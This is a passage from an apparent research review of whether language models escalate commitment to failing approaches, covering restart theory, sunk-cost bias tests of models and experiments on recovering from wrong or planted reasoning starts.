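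Their explanation is that a few early choices largely determine the rest. When the program gets one of these wrong, it can search an enormous set of combinations that contains no solution. Restarting lets it make the early choices again. On a larger grid, with a total of 300 backtracks, the program failed about 70% of the time without restarts and about 0.01% of the time when it restarted after every 4 backtracks. On a block-stacking puzzle, where they found no heavy tail, restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

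The false circle may be the same sort of early mistake. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) offers some support for this. It took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces shown, the continuation success rate was high at the early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. Since all these traces had failed, the rate was bound to be low near the end, but the sharp fall suggests that a particular step caused much of the failure. It also suggests that a model can often do better by going back to a point before the fall, and keeping the useful work, than by restarting completely.

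The search programs in this analogy keep going until they find a correct answer, but a language model can finish quickly and be wrong. Restart theory therefore applies to reasoning models only if something can reliably reject the wrong answers.

### Repairing, replanning and abandoning

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) presents a theoretical, mathematical model of going partway back. Tewari checked the model's results numerically but ran no experiments with AI agents.

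In this model, an agent discovers that part of its plan no longer works. Repair costs more when more of the plan is damaged, and a repaired plan may be worse than a new one. Replanning has a fixed cost. The agent should therefore repair the plan when the damage is below some threshold, replan when it is above, and abandon the goal if neither is worth the cost. In Tewari's illustrative figures, replanning costs 3 units. If we ignore the interests of other people who rely on the plan, repair costs about 0.6 units when 10% of the plan is damaged and 5.4 units when half is, counting the loss in quality. The threshold is about 32%.

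One broken step can require much more rechecking in a plan where each step depends on the one before. In a serial plan of 30 steps, a randomly chosen failure forces the agent to recheck 15.5 steps on average, including the broken one. If the 30 steps instead form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. A long derivation is usually closer to the serial plan, so finding an early error is a reason to go back a long way.

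Tewari also shows that an agent may rationally keep to a plan that it would never choose if it were starting over, because changing plans takes effort and the current plan is only slightly worse. So a researcher can't demonstrate escalation just by showing that a model would have picked a different approach at the start.

### Why the rule is hard to apply

To use the rule, a model has to estimate its chances of success from a trace that may contain mistakes. For example, an attempt built on the false circle can look nearly finished, so the model would overestimate its continuation success rate. It would then stay with the attempt too long because of an unnoticed error, not because of the work already done.

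A researcher can avoid this difficulty by sampling, but a model solving a single problem usually doesn't have the token budget to do so. In the worked example, 16 continuations of 2,000 tokens each would use 32,000 tokens, as many as four fresh attempts. Sampling makes more sense during training, when developers can build the comparison into the reward.

A diagnosis that uses fewer tokens may still be worthwhile. Suppose that the model has 8,500 tokens left and that its prefix is equally likely to be sound or derailed. Without knowing which, it should restart, since continuing succeeds only 45% of the time on average. If it could find out using 500 tokens, it would finish the sound attempts and restart the others, and so succeed 70% of the time. But if almost every prefix at this stage were derailed, it would do better to skip the diagnosis. Tewari proves more generally that measuring the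 damage has value only if the result could change the decision.

Restarting after a fixed number of tokens is simple, but in the worked example a limit of 6,000 would discard the sound prefix along with the derailed one. A higher limit would save the sound prefix but waste more tokens on derailed attempts. The right limit can also be hard to guess. On one planning problem, Gomes and colleagues found that restarting after every 16 backtracks led to a solution in 1,861 backtracks on average. A limit of 4 raised the average to 147,816, and a limit of 250 raised it to 13,456.

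In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that restarting after a fixed time limit is optimal if the full distribution of run times is known and only the elapsed time of a run can be observed. For an unknown distribution, they devised a schedule of short runs with occasional longer ones, in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. Its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed limit by at most a logarithmic factor. That slowdown can still be large, and *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that the schedule can be slower than never restarting, for example when every run takes the same time.

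A program can do better than a fixed limit by monitoring how its search is going. Kautz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a run's early choices whether it would be long, and used the predictions to decide when to restart. Judging by the run times they report, this cut the expected search by 20% to 50% compared with the best fixed limit, although their summary says about 40% to 65%. Predictions were more accurate after 100 choices than after 10, but the program was faster overall when it decided after 10, because it spent less time on bad runs.

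Their classifier used measurements such as the number of choices still open, which a program can read whether or not the search is going well. A reasoning model lacks this advantage because it relies largely on its own account of its progress, and that account can be confident even when the reasoning is mistaken.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) uses a stricter test for coding agents. It replays recorded runs and lets a stopping policy end some of them after 20,000 tokens. A replacement run counts as a success only if it solves the task with the remaining tokens, and the policy loses credit for every run it ended that would have succeeded. A policy that spots most failing runs can therefore still do harm if the replacements also fail or if it ends too many would-be successful ones.

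## Do models favour sunk costs when the choice is described to them?

The stopping rule gives no weight to past spending. The quickest way to test whether a model follows it is to describe a failing project in a prompt and ask what to do next. Researchers have mostly used questions from the human experiments. A model that decides alone usually backs away from the failing project, often more readily than people do. The exceptions are prompts that add social or personal pressure, and a game in which the model must work out for itself that its goal is no longer worth pursuing.

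### A model as the investor

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies. The first study, with 2,000 trials, stayed close to Staw's experiment. The model played a financial executive, and in half of the trials a predecessor had made the first choice.

The table shows how much of the final $20 million went to the division chosen earlier, next to Staw's approximate figures for people.

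| Who made the first choice | Results since then | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision maker | Bad | $13 million | $4.65 million |
| The decision maker | Good | $8–9 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else | Bad | $8–9 million | $5.18 million |
| Someone else | Good | $8–9 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini invested least in the condition in which Staw's students invested most. It mostly followed performance, giving about a quarter of the money to a weak division and about 70% to a strong one, whoever had chosen it.

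After bad results, the model gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen than to one it had inherited. The difference is statistically reliable, but it may have little to do with who chose the division. When the model had made the choice, and only then, the researchers told it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have made it more cautious.

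Barkett and colleagues call the model's behaviour "rational divestment". That may be too generous, since funding the weak division isn't necessarily a mistake, and a model that always funded the division with better recent results would produce similar figures. Still, the behaviour clearly differs from the pattern Staw found. Like Staw's experiment, the study is relevant to the negative-feedback and ownership tests but can't show whether commitment grows with the amount spent.

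In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first choice. When the vice president proposed putting more money into a division that had done badly, the model did not support the plan in any of the 500 trials. The figures for the other three conditions are hard to interpret because the paper describes the same percentages as support for the vice president's plan in one place and as support for escalation in another.

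### Pairs of models and personal pressure

The third study had two instances of the model exchange three rounds of messages before splitting the money. In all 500 trials, the first investment had gone badly and responsibility for it was high. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one instance had the final say and the other only advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two decided jointly as peers.

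These rates can't be compared directly with the first study's results. The first study reports dollars, while the third reports a rate without stating the threshold for escalation, and it had no single-investor condition measured the same way. The third study's reported allocations also conflict. It lists the average share given to the consumer division as 0.462 under the vice president and 0.992 among peers, which are the same numbers as the escalation rates, but it gives the overall average as 0.487. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73, so it is unclear how much money the peers put into the failing division. I would not rely much on the 99% figure until someone repeats the study with a single-investor control.

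The fourth study combined many pressures in one prompt. The model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades while it declined and a rival division gained momentum. The character was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay, feared for their job and reputation, and held stock options tied to the failing division. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and in 97% of trials it gave that division at least 60%.

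This shows that a prompt can get o4-mini to fund a failing project heavily, but it is much weaker evidence of escalation. The stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division, and the prompt asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs and thinking about their legacy. There was no version without these pressures, so we can't tell which of them mattered, or whether the model was just playing the character as written.

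The researchers compared the 69% with an even split. Judging by the first study, o4-mini would normally give a failing division much less than half, so the prompt may have had a larger effect than that comparison suggests. But this doesn't help identify the cause.

### Whose decision was it?

An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias across 200 management scenarios. Its escalation test measures the effect of ownership. The model rates from 0% to 100% how strongly it intends to change a past decision, either its own or someone else's. The score is its rating for someone else's decision minus its rating for its own, divided by the larger of the two. For example, a model that answers 80% for someone else's decision and 70% for its own scores 10/80, or about 0.13.

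GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation. Escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases by average score across the 20 models. The tenth-ranked bias averaged 0.24, so escalation averaged no more than that. This suggests that the models are at most modestly reluctant to reverse their own decisions.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists sunk cost among the biases that the dataset covers, but sunk cost isn't one of the dataset's 30 biases. The escalation test mentions no money or effort already spent, so it can't measure a sunk cost effect.

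Other tests in the same dataset are arguably more informative about failing investments. People tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, a pattern called the disposition effect. On average, the models instead strongly preferred to sell the asset that had lost value. They also tended to reject whichever option the prompt described as the status quo. Both results fit o4-mini's tendency to move money out of the weak division.

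A past loss can still affect a model's choice. In one test, GPT-4o had to decide whether to make an investment again after losing the first one or, in another version, whether to invest after losing the same amount on something unrelated. Its answers differed greatly between the two versions, in the same direction as people's, with a score of 0.74. People are less willing to pay twice for the same thing, such as a lost theatre ticket, than to pay once after losing an equal amount of cash. Here past spending discourages further spending, which is the opposite of escalation.

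### Money already spent

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the past-investment test, because they compare the same kind of decision with and without money already spent. In the first, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) described projects to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and asked whether to continue or abandon each one. Bose measured how much more often the model chose to continue when the question included a sentence about prior investment.

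Bose ran this comparison in twelve conditions with 160 answers per cell. The prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented the question as a routine task. The story was either the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure, and the model had an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. The difference was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 0.019, or three answers out of 160, in the other three. The largest difference was in the opposite direction to a sunk cost effect. Bose puts the difference in humans at about 0.35.

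This is a very clear null result, but the question made it easy to get. It stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that answers accordingly has followed the evidence, but it has not had to judge whether a project is failing. If it almost never continues in either version, past spending also has little room to make a visible difference.

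The second study, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), tested Jev, a model built for fast decisions by software. Jev assigns a probability to each available answer and selects the most probable one, without writing a chain of thought. The researchers could therefore see changes in these probabilities even when Jev's choice stayed the same.

They used a question from Arkes and Blumer and an edited version of it, each with and without past spending. Jev refused to invest in all 2,000 answers. But the average probability it assigned to investing rose when money had already been spent:

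| Version | No past spending | Past spending, "No" listed first | Past spending, "Yes" listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00% | 7.12% | 5.92% |
| Edited | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.39% |

A rise from 1% to 7.12% multiplies the odds of investing by about 7.6. If past spending multiplied the odds by the same factor in an otherwise evenly balanced decision, it would raise the probability of investing from 50% to 88%. The effect may not carry over this way, but an experiment that uses a question with an obvious answer can miss an influence that would matter in a closer case. In Bose's experiment, an increase from, say, 0.1% to 0.8% would add only about one answer in 160, too few to distinguish from chance.

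The rise in the probability of investing may not all be bias, because the original question, as described, fits the aircraft project, where past spending also comes with better prospects. A cleaner experiment, which neither study runs, would keep future costs and benefits identical and close to balanced, and vary only the past spending over several amounts.

Other results are mixed. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects in eight models. Imperatrice and colleagues cite two other studies. He and Liu (2025) found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and a 2026 study of mental accounting by Zhen-Song Chen and colleagues found effects that varied in strength and direction between models and conditions. Overall, the effect is small or absent in most described choices, but not all.

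Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models, but none concerns sunk costs. One result is indirectly relevant, because prospect theory explains the sunk cost effect partly by people's willingness to gamble when they face a loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers every time, taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss. These older models therefore showed a tendency that helps explain the sunk cost effect in people, though they may not have shown the effect itself if tested.

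### When the model has read the experiment

Sunk costs are a standard textbook topic, so a model's training data probably contains the famous questions, the usual human answers and the advice to ignore past spending. This overlap between training data and test material, or something close to it, is called contamination, and it can distort results in either direction. A model might give the usual human answer because its training data included such answers, or the correct one because the data included the advice.

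Bose found a clear example of the first problem. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83% of trials using the textbook version and 39% of those using an invented version. It sometimes stated the correct answer and then overrode it. A researcher who ran only the named version might conclude that the model is susceptible to social pressure, when it may only have been reproducing a famous experiment's result.

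Jev is an example of the second. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Having both can't be more likely than having the job. Jev answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times, but got an edited version wrong all 500 times. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time. Its perfect score on the well-known version was therefore very weak evidence that it would apply the rule elsewhere.

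The sunk cost results are more robust than this. Bose found no effect with either the textbook story or the invented one, and Jev refused to invest under both versions, so the models were probably not just recalling the answer to one particular question. However, each study had only one original and one altered story, and asking a model the same question hundreds of times measures its consistency on that question more than its response to sunk costs in general.

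New stories also don't remove the most important kind of familiarity, which is with the general advice to ignore sunk costs. A model can apply that advice to any story about whether to continue after past spending. I don't think this makes the null results spurious, because a model that applies the advice to an unfamiliar story has learned something useful. But the results are a poor guide to how models behave when nothing cues the advice. People show a similar gap between learning the advice and applying it, since having studied sunk costs made little difference to how students answered the ski-trip question.

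A model working through a long proof has to notice that its approach has failed, consider abandoning it, and estimate whether a new approach would do better, all without being told of the failure or asked whether to continue. Someone who answers questions about sunk costs well can still be bad at all three.

### A game with outdated goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that removes some of these cues. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many fishing nets as possible. Each round offers different quantities of crab, octopus and fish, and the player chooses one of the three. A net holds only one kind of animal, so taking a different kind empties it. The quantities drift over time and sometimes jump, so abandoning a partly filled net can be worthwhile.

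Suppose a net can hold 33 units and already contains 15 units of crab, and each round now yields either 2 units of crab or 6 of octopus. Filling the rest of the net with crab takes nine more rounds, while starting again with octopus takes six, so the player should switch even though this throws away 15 units. If the net already contains 27 units of crab, filling it takes only three more rounds, so the player should stay. Players are never told which choice is better.

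For each player, the researchers estimated an indifference point, the value of switching at which the player is equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player's is zero. A positive number means the player stays too long, and a negative one means it leaves too early. The researchers ran each model 40 times and compared the results with existing data from people.

| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
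|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B stayed too long to about the same degree as people, and GPT-5 stayed longer still. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices, left too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever left. It switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, so the researchers couldn't calculate an indifference point for it. The order of the offers changed at random, so Claude wasn't just picking the first one listed.

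This is the best evidence in these studies that models can stay with a goal when they have a better option. It contrasts sharply with the refusals in the written questions, but the studies used different models, so the comparison isn't controlled. Giving one model both a written question and a game with the same numbers would be very useful.

The game does not show that past investment caused a player to stay. The contents of the net reflect past effort, but they also affect how long it takes to finish, so they are a good reason to stay. A player could also have a positive indifference point because it dislikes switching in general, calculates badly, or expects the poor offers to improve. To pass the past-investment test, a model would have to stay more often after putting more rounds into the net, with the same amount left to collect and the same offers available.

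Plain repetition is another possible cause, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt listed the earlier rounds, so if a model kept choosing crab, its prompt would soon contain a long record of that choice. In the main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues, players chose which of six potions to try to make in each of 144 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although it succeeded in only 7% of rounds. A potion has at most 24 possible recipes, so a model that sticks with one potion for most of the game and never succeeds must be retrying recipes that have already failed. Failed attempts produce nothing that the model would lose by switching, so this looks more like copying an earlier choice than protecting an investment.

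Reasoning might reduce this repetition, but the evidence is limited. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort and didn't report a version of the fishing game in which models reasoned step by step. In the potion task, asking Qwen3 32B to reason in up to 100 words before each choice cut its rate of repeating a goal from 94% to 69%. GPT-5.4, which played through a website with medium reasoning effort, still tended to choose the same goals and recipes whether or not they had worked.

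Contamination is a concern here too, because the human data from the fishing game were public and Molinaro and colleagues couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been trained on them. That might explain why Gemini resembled people so closely, but not why GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted more than people did.

Changing course is still easier in the game than in a long chain of thought. Every round shows the model the alternatives with a number attached to each, so it never has to think of another approach or guess how well one might work.

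## Can models recover from a wrong start?

When a model begins a proof badly, it may have only its own text from which to detect the mistake. Researchers study recovery by giving a model a bad start and letting it continue. Models usually repair a single damaged step in a problem that is easy for them. They do much worse when the bad start is long, or when it comes from one of their own failures on a hard problem.

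### The prefix method

Researchers usually test recovery by applying the comparison from the better-exit test to failed attempts. They sample many attempts at a problem that the model solves only some of the time, choose one that ended in a wrong answer, and keep only its opening, such as the first 15% of its tokens. They then compare the continuation success rate from this prefix with the restart success rate.

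If the model always noticed and repaired its bad starts, the two rates would be equal. The continuation success rate is usually lower, but a gap will appear whenever some starts are more promising than others, so it doesn't directly measure how badly the model corrects itself.

Suppose half of a model's starts are good and lead to a correct answer 90% of the time, while the other half are poor and do so 30% of the time. Fresh attempts then succeed 60% of the time. Of the 40 in 100 that fail, 35 had a poor start. Continuing again from the starts of failed attempts therefore succeeds 37.5% of the time, 22.5 percentage points below a fresh attempt.

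The gap equals the variance in success rates between starts, divided by the failure rate of fresh attempts (here, 0.09 / 0.40 = 0.225). It is zero only if the start makes no difference, so the method is a good test of path dependence, but it can't show why the start matters. A poor start may contain an error, or it may commit the model to a slow approach that it rarely finishes.

The researcher also knows how the attempt ended, information that is not available to the model partway through. In this example, a model that abandoned every start and began again would still succeed 60% of the time, and would waste the tokens used on the abandoned starts. Restarting helps only if the model can distinguish poor starts from good ones.

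### The Prefix Dominance Trap

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied this method to QwQ-32B and several smaller models, using problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each model, it took one failed attempt at each of ten problems that the model could sometimes solve. It kept the first 15% of each attempt and sampled 16 continuations from each.

Accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points for every model tested. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) dropped 19.88 points. The paper calls this the "Prefix Dominance Trap". If fresh attempts succeeded 60% of the time, a 20-point gap would imply a standard deviation of about 28 points in success rates across starts. That is a large spread to come from the first 15% of an attempt, although each model's figure is based on only ten starts.

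The paper's remedy is to share findings between parallel attempts. Every few thousand tokens, the model summarizes each attempt in at most 256 tokens, and a routing rule passes some of these summaries to other attempts. This narrowed the 14B model's gap from 19.88 to 7.81 points. Even when the first 30% of every attempt came from a failed one, sharing raised the success rate from 28.75% to 41.88%. The bad starts were still in the prefixes, so they had not made the right answer unreachable. The attempts may have contained nothing to suggest a different approach, which a summary from another attempt could provide.

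Models have less room to recover when more of the original reasoning is kept. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) kept the first 75% of each reasoning trace and regenerated the rest. After a wrong start, the model typically continued the same faulty reasoning, sometimes to a different wrong answer.

### Planted thoughts

Researchers can also supply the bad start themselves. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of text at the start of a model's chain of thought: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a complete but wrong solution by a weaker model. Their main tests used five models with 7B to 70B parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning traces of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

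When Yang and colleagues asked the models to judge such text, most recognised it as unhelpful, and larger models did so better, but all the models had trouble identifying the wrong solutions. When the same text formed the start of a model's own reasoning, however, accuracy fell for all four kinds, by up to 92% of its original value.

Larger models did not recover more reliably. When the planted text was the first tenth of the reasoning about an unrelated question, the smallest model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B model's failures in this condition. In 29 of them, the model checked its reasoning at least once, but it checked only details within the unrelated reasoning and never detected that it was answering the wrong question. Similarly, the check in the geometry case relied on the false circle.

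Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

A model working on a mathematics problem would almost never start writing about photosynthesis, so these failures partly reflect how models handle strange text. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, came a little closer to natural errors by interrupting a model's successful trace with a passage the same model had written about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models normally solved every time, they still reached the right answer in 74.9% of cases on average, compared with 59.1% for coding.

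A model's scores on ordinary tests were a poor predictor of whether it would recover from a wrong start. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average score on the mathematics benchmarks but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker model, recovered 98.4% of the time.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took correct traces from nine models and damaged one step at a time, for example by adding a faulty deduction, inventing a mathematical fact or inserting random characters. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a model as having recovered if at least five were correct. Recovery was nearly perfect in most conditions. Larger models recovered more reliably, and damage near the start was harder to recover from. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading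 text sometimes made traces more than 200% longer.

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies tested recovery under different conditions. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, and kept the earlier steps of a correct solution, so a model could ignore the damaged step and carry on. Yang and colleagues replaced the whole start and sometimes supplied a complete wrong answer. The prefixes in *Learning from Peers* came from problems that the models often failed anyway. Models can evidently reject a bad step, but that is only weak evidence of how often they abandon an approach of their own that still looks plausible to them.

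The studies disagree about whether model size helps recovery. Larger models recovered better from one damaged step, but not from short stretches of unrelated reasoning. This may be because larger models are better at following the line of reasoning in the text, which helps when most of the text is sound and hurts when it is unrelated to the problem.

### Thinking traps

Chen and colleagues studied errors that arise naturally. They define a thinking trap as a wrong commitment that later checks and new attempts fail to revise. The commitment can be a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification, but not a small arithmetic slip. The trap index is the position of the first segment that contains such a commitment.

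A trap's escape probability is the share of continuations that succeed when started from points after the mistake, preferably points where the model was questioning the mistake or trying another method.

Chen and colleagues examined 484 wrong answers to hard mathematics problems and labelled 89% of them as traps. The share was 93% for the smallest model (4B parameters) and 80% for the largest (120B). They found that 44% of traps occurred in the first fifth of the trace.

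They then tested where to cut the reasoning. For the 20B model, cutting just before the wrong commitment led to a correct answer in 17.5% of retries, compared with 6.7% for cutting later, where the model was trying to check or repair its reasoning, and 4.3% for cutting at random positions. The order was the same for the 4B model (13.9% for the earliest cut and 9.5% for cuts at later checks) and the 8B model (16.5% and 10.4%).

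This is good evidence that the wrong step and the text built on it reduce a model's chances of success. But even with that text removed, more than four in five retries failed. The comparison also lacks fresh attempts, so it doesn't show whether removing the text only restored the model's normal chances. That would be the case if fresh attempts at these problems succeeded about 17.5% of the time. If they succeeded 40% of the time, the text before the supposed trap would also be doing harm, and a full restart would be better.

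### The restart controller

Chen and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a controller, a separate 4B model that reads a reasoning model's trace and predicts where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it. If the predicted probability of escape is at least 0.6, the controller leaves the trace alone. Otherwise it deletes everything from the predicted trap onwards and has the reasoning model continue from there. If the probability is 0.1 or less, it also makes the reasoning model's word choices more random or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

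The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, and the extra tokens that restarting required.

| Model | Without restarts | With the controller | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 50.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 79.2% | 20% |

Only the 8B model gained much, and the 120B model gained nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models' prefixes are often nearly correct, so a misplaced cut discards useful work. The controller often misplaced the cut. When it detected a trap, it identified the exact segment only 29% of the time and came within three segments 55% of the time.

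Restarting too readily lowered accuracy. On the four benchmarks used for this comparison, the 20B model averaged 71.5% without restarts, 73.9% with the full controller, and 69.1% when the controller restarted at every trap it detected. Cutting the reasoning at a fixed point, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, gave 72.6% to 73.1%. Cuts that ignored the content of the reasoning therefore produced roughly half to two-thirds of the controller's gain for this model. For the 4B model, fixed cuts brought essentially no gain, so locating the error seems to have mattered more there.

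### What the trap label measures

The 89% figure is better understood as the share of failed attempts that a judge could trace to one serious mistake. It doesn't measure how rarely models recover from mistakes, because it covers only failed attempts, which can't include a successful repair of whatever made the answer wrong. Even if a model repaired 99 of every 100 serious mistakes, many of its remaining failures could still be traced to one.

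That judge was another language model, GLM-4.7. It was instructed to find exactly one trap, although it was also allowed to leave the response blank. It was also given the correct answer to the problem, which makes a real error easier to find but also makes a reasonable guess look like a blunder. Two people reviewed 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 93%, but reviewing existing labels is a weaker test than finding the errors independently.

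In the larger dataset for training the controller, the judge labeled 406 of 4,680 traces as trapped without escape even though their final answers were correct. Either the judge had flagged a mistake that wasn't there, or the mistake was harmless, or the model had recovered without the trace showing it. Chen and colleagues removed these traces before training, along with 613 with other inconsistencies.

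The filtered data still contain many recoveries. On 200 of the problems, three of the four models answered correctly, so at most 200 attempts at them were wrong. After filtering, 591 attempts at these problems remained, and 313 had a labelled trap. So at least 113 attempts, or at least 29% of the remaining correct ones, contained a trap and still reached the right answer. If the labels are roughly right, models often recover from serious mistakes, at least on problems that most of them can solve.

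### Failures that could have gone otherwise

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* that errors come early. In failed traces from a 1.5B model, more than 85% of the points where valid reasoning first turned invalid occurred in the first 30% of the trace. When the researchers kept the text up to the last valid segment and sampled other continuations, at least one reached the correct answer in more than 20% of failed traces.

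This shows that the model could have solved, from the same point, many of the problems it failed. But the prefix ended before the wrong step, so the model only had to avoid the mistake, not recover from it. Requiring only one success among several samples is also a generous standard. With 16 tries, a model with a 5% chance of success per continuation would meet it more than half the time.

How a correction reaches the model may matter more than its wording. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* compared two ways of adding the same words after a failed prefix. Inserting words such as "Wait" or "Solve with a different way" into the model's own reasoning made little difference, and "turtle" worked about as well. Closing the model's turn and presenting the words as a new user message raised success rates substantially. The earlier reasoning was still in the context, so its presence alone had not prevented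 the model from changing course.

The researchers built a system that chooses where to cut a failed attempt and then adds a user message asking for a concise solution. Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. Choosing the cut this way also worked better than discarding the failed attempt and starting again. However, many of the failures were probably unfinished attempts rather than wrong paths. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored only 5.8% on the 2024 AIME in this experiment because its traces often hit the token limit, while Chen and colleagues measured 75.0% for the same model on the same competition. When the researchers doubled the limit, their system's lead over the best alternative fell from 16.2 points to 4.9.

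Similar caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' results. Their system briefly tries alternatives when the model seems uncertain, and forces an answer if the model hesitates near its token limit. The full system raised a 7B model's average accuracy from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the forced-answer rule, accuracy rose only to 53.0%, so most of the improvement came from finishing in time.

### Going back over the same ground

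Some models struggle to backtrack even in tasks that are mostly backtracking. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) had QwQ search for words in a grid of letters by moving between neighbouring squares. When a path fails, the solver must return to an earlier square and try another direction. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the words got longer, and the model had great difficulty once a word required about 20 steps. In its traces, it repeatedly checked the same failed paths without exploring new ones.

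Ding and colleagues then used GPT-5 to inspect QwQ's wrong answers across the whole benchmark. It found backtracking failures in 89.2% of them, where QwQ explored too few alternatives or kept rechecking the same reasoning. As with the trap label, there is no matching figure for correct answers.

GPT-5 also found that 71.1% of the wrong answers contained retrieval failures, where the model forgot or misread something earlier in its text. At least 60% of the wrong answers must therefore have had both problems. Returning to a dead end after losing track of the first attempt is different from escalation of commitment, which means persisting because of what has already been invested.

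Training affects how well models recover from a wrong start. *BODHI* (2026) tested models at about 2,500 dead ends in mazes, where the only way to reach the goal was to reverse the last move. Models backtracked more readily after reinforcement learning than after distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues improved recovery by training models on the starts of failed attempts, though the models became slightly worse at following correct starts. *Re²* (2026) also aims to improve recovery, by training models to restart.

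### Changing course without words

A few models reason without writing anything down, by passing their internal values through the same layers repeatedly before answering. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a 3.5B model of this kind on 260 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it gave each answer option after every pass. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

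Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three passes and the model later settled on another. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the model was often dropping a superficial first guess. But only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. Reversing also may not have caused the higher accuracy, because the model may reverse more often on questions where it has the knowledge to correct itself.

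Each pass in this model updates the internal values and leaves no written record of the rejected answer. This could make changing course easier than in a chain of thought, where the old reasoning remains in the prefix. But switching between four listed answers is much easier than finding a new approach to a proof, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the lack of a written record helps.

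*Resample the Answer* (2026) compares continuing and restarting more closely, in puzzle-solving models that repeatedly revise an internal state and a draft answer. After a failure, the researchers drew a new draft and either kept the internal state or reset it. With 16 retries, which they did made no significant difference on either of two puzzle benchmarks. With 64, keeping the state solved slightly more of the failed puzzles on one benchmark (98% against 96%) and fewer on the other (45% against 54%). In these models, keeping the internal state had little consistent effect once the draft had changed.

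### Does more work make a path harder to leave?

The prefix experiments show strong path dependence, and the gap between continuing and restarting is relevant to the better-exit test. The past-investment test requires prospects to be held equal. None of these experiments does this, but three report how recovery changes with length or position.

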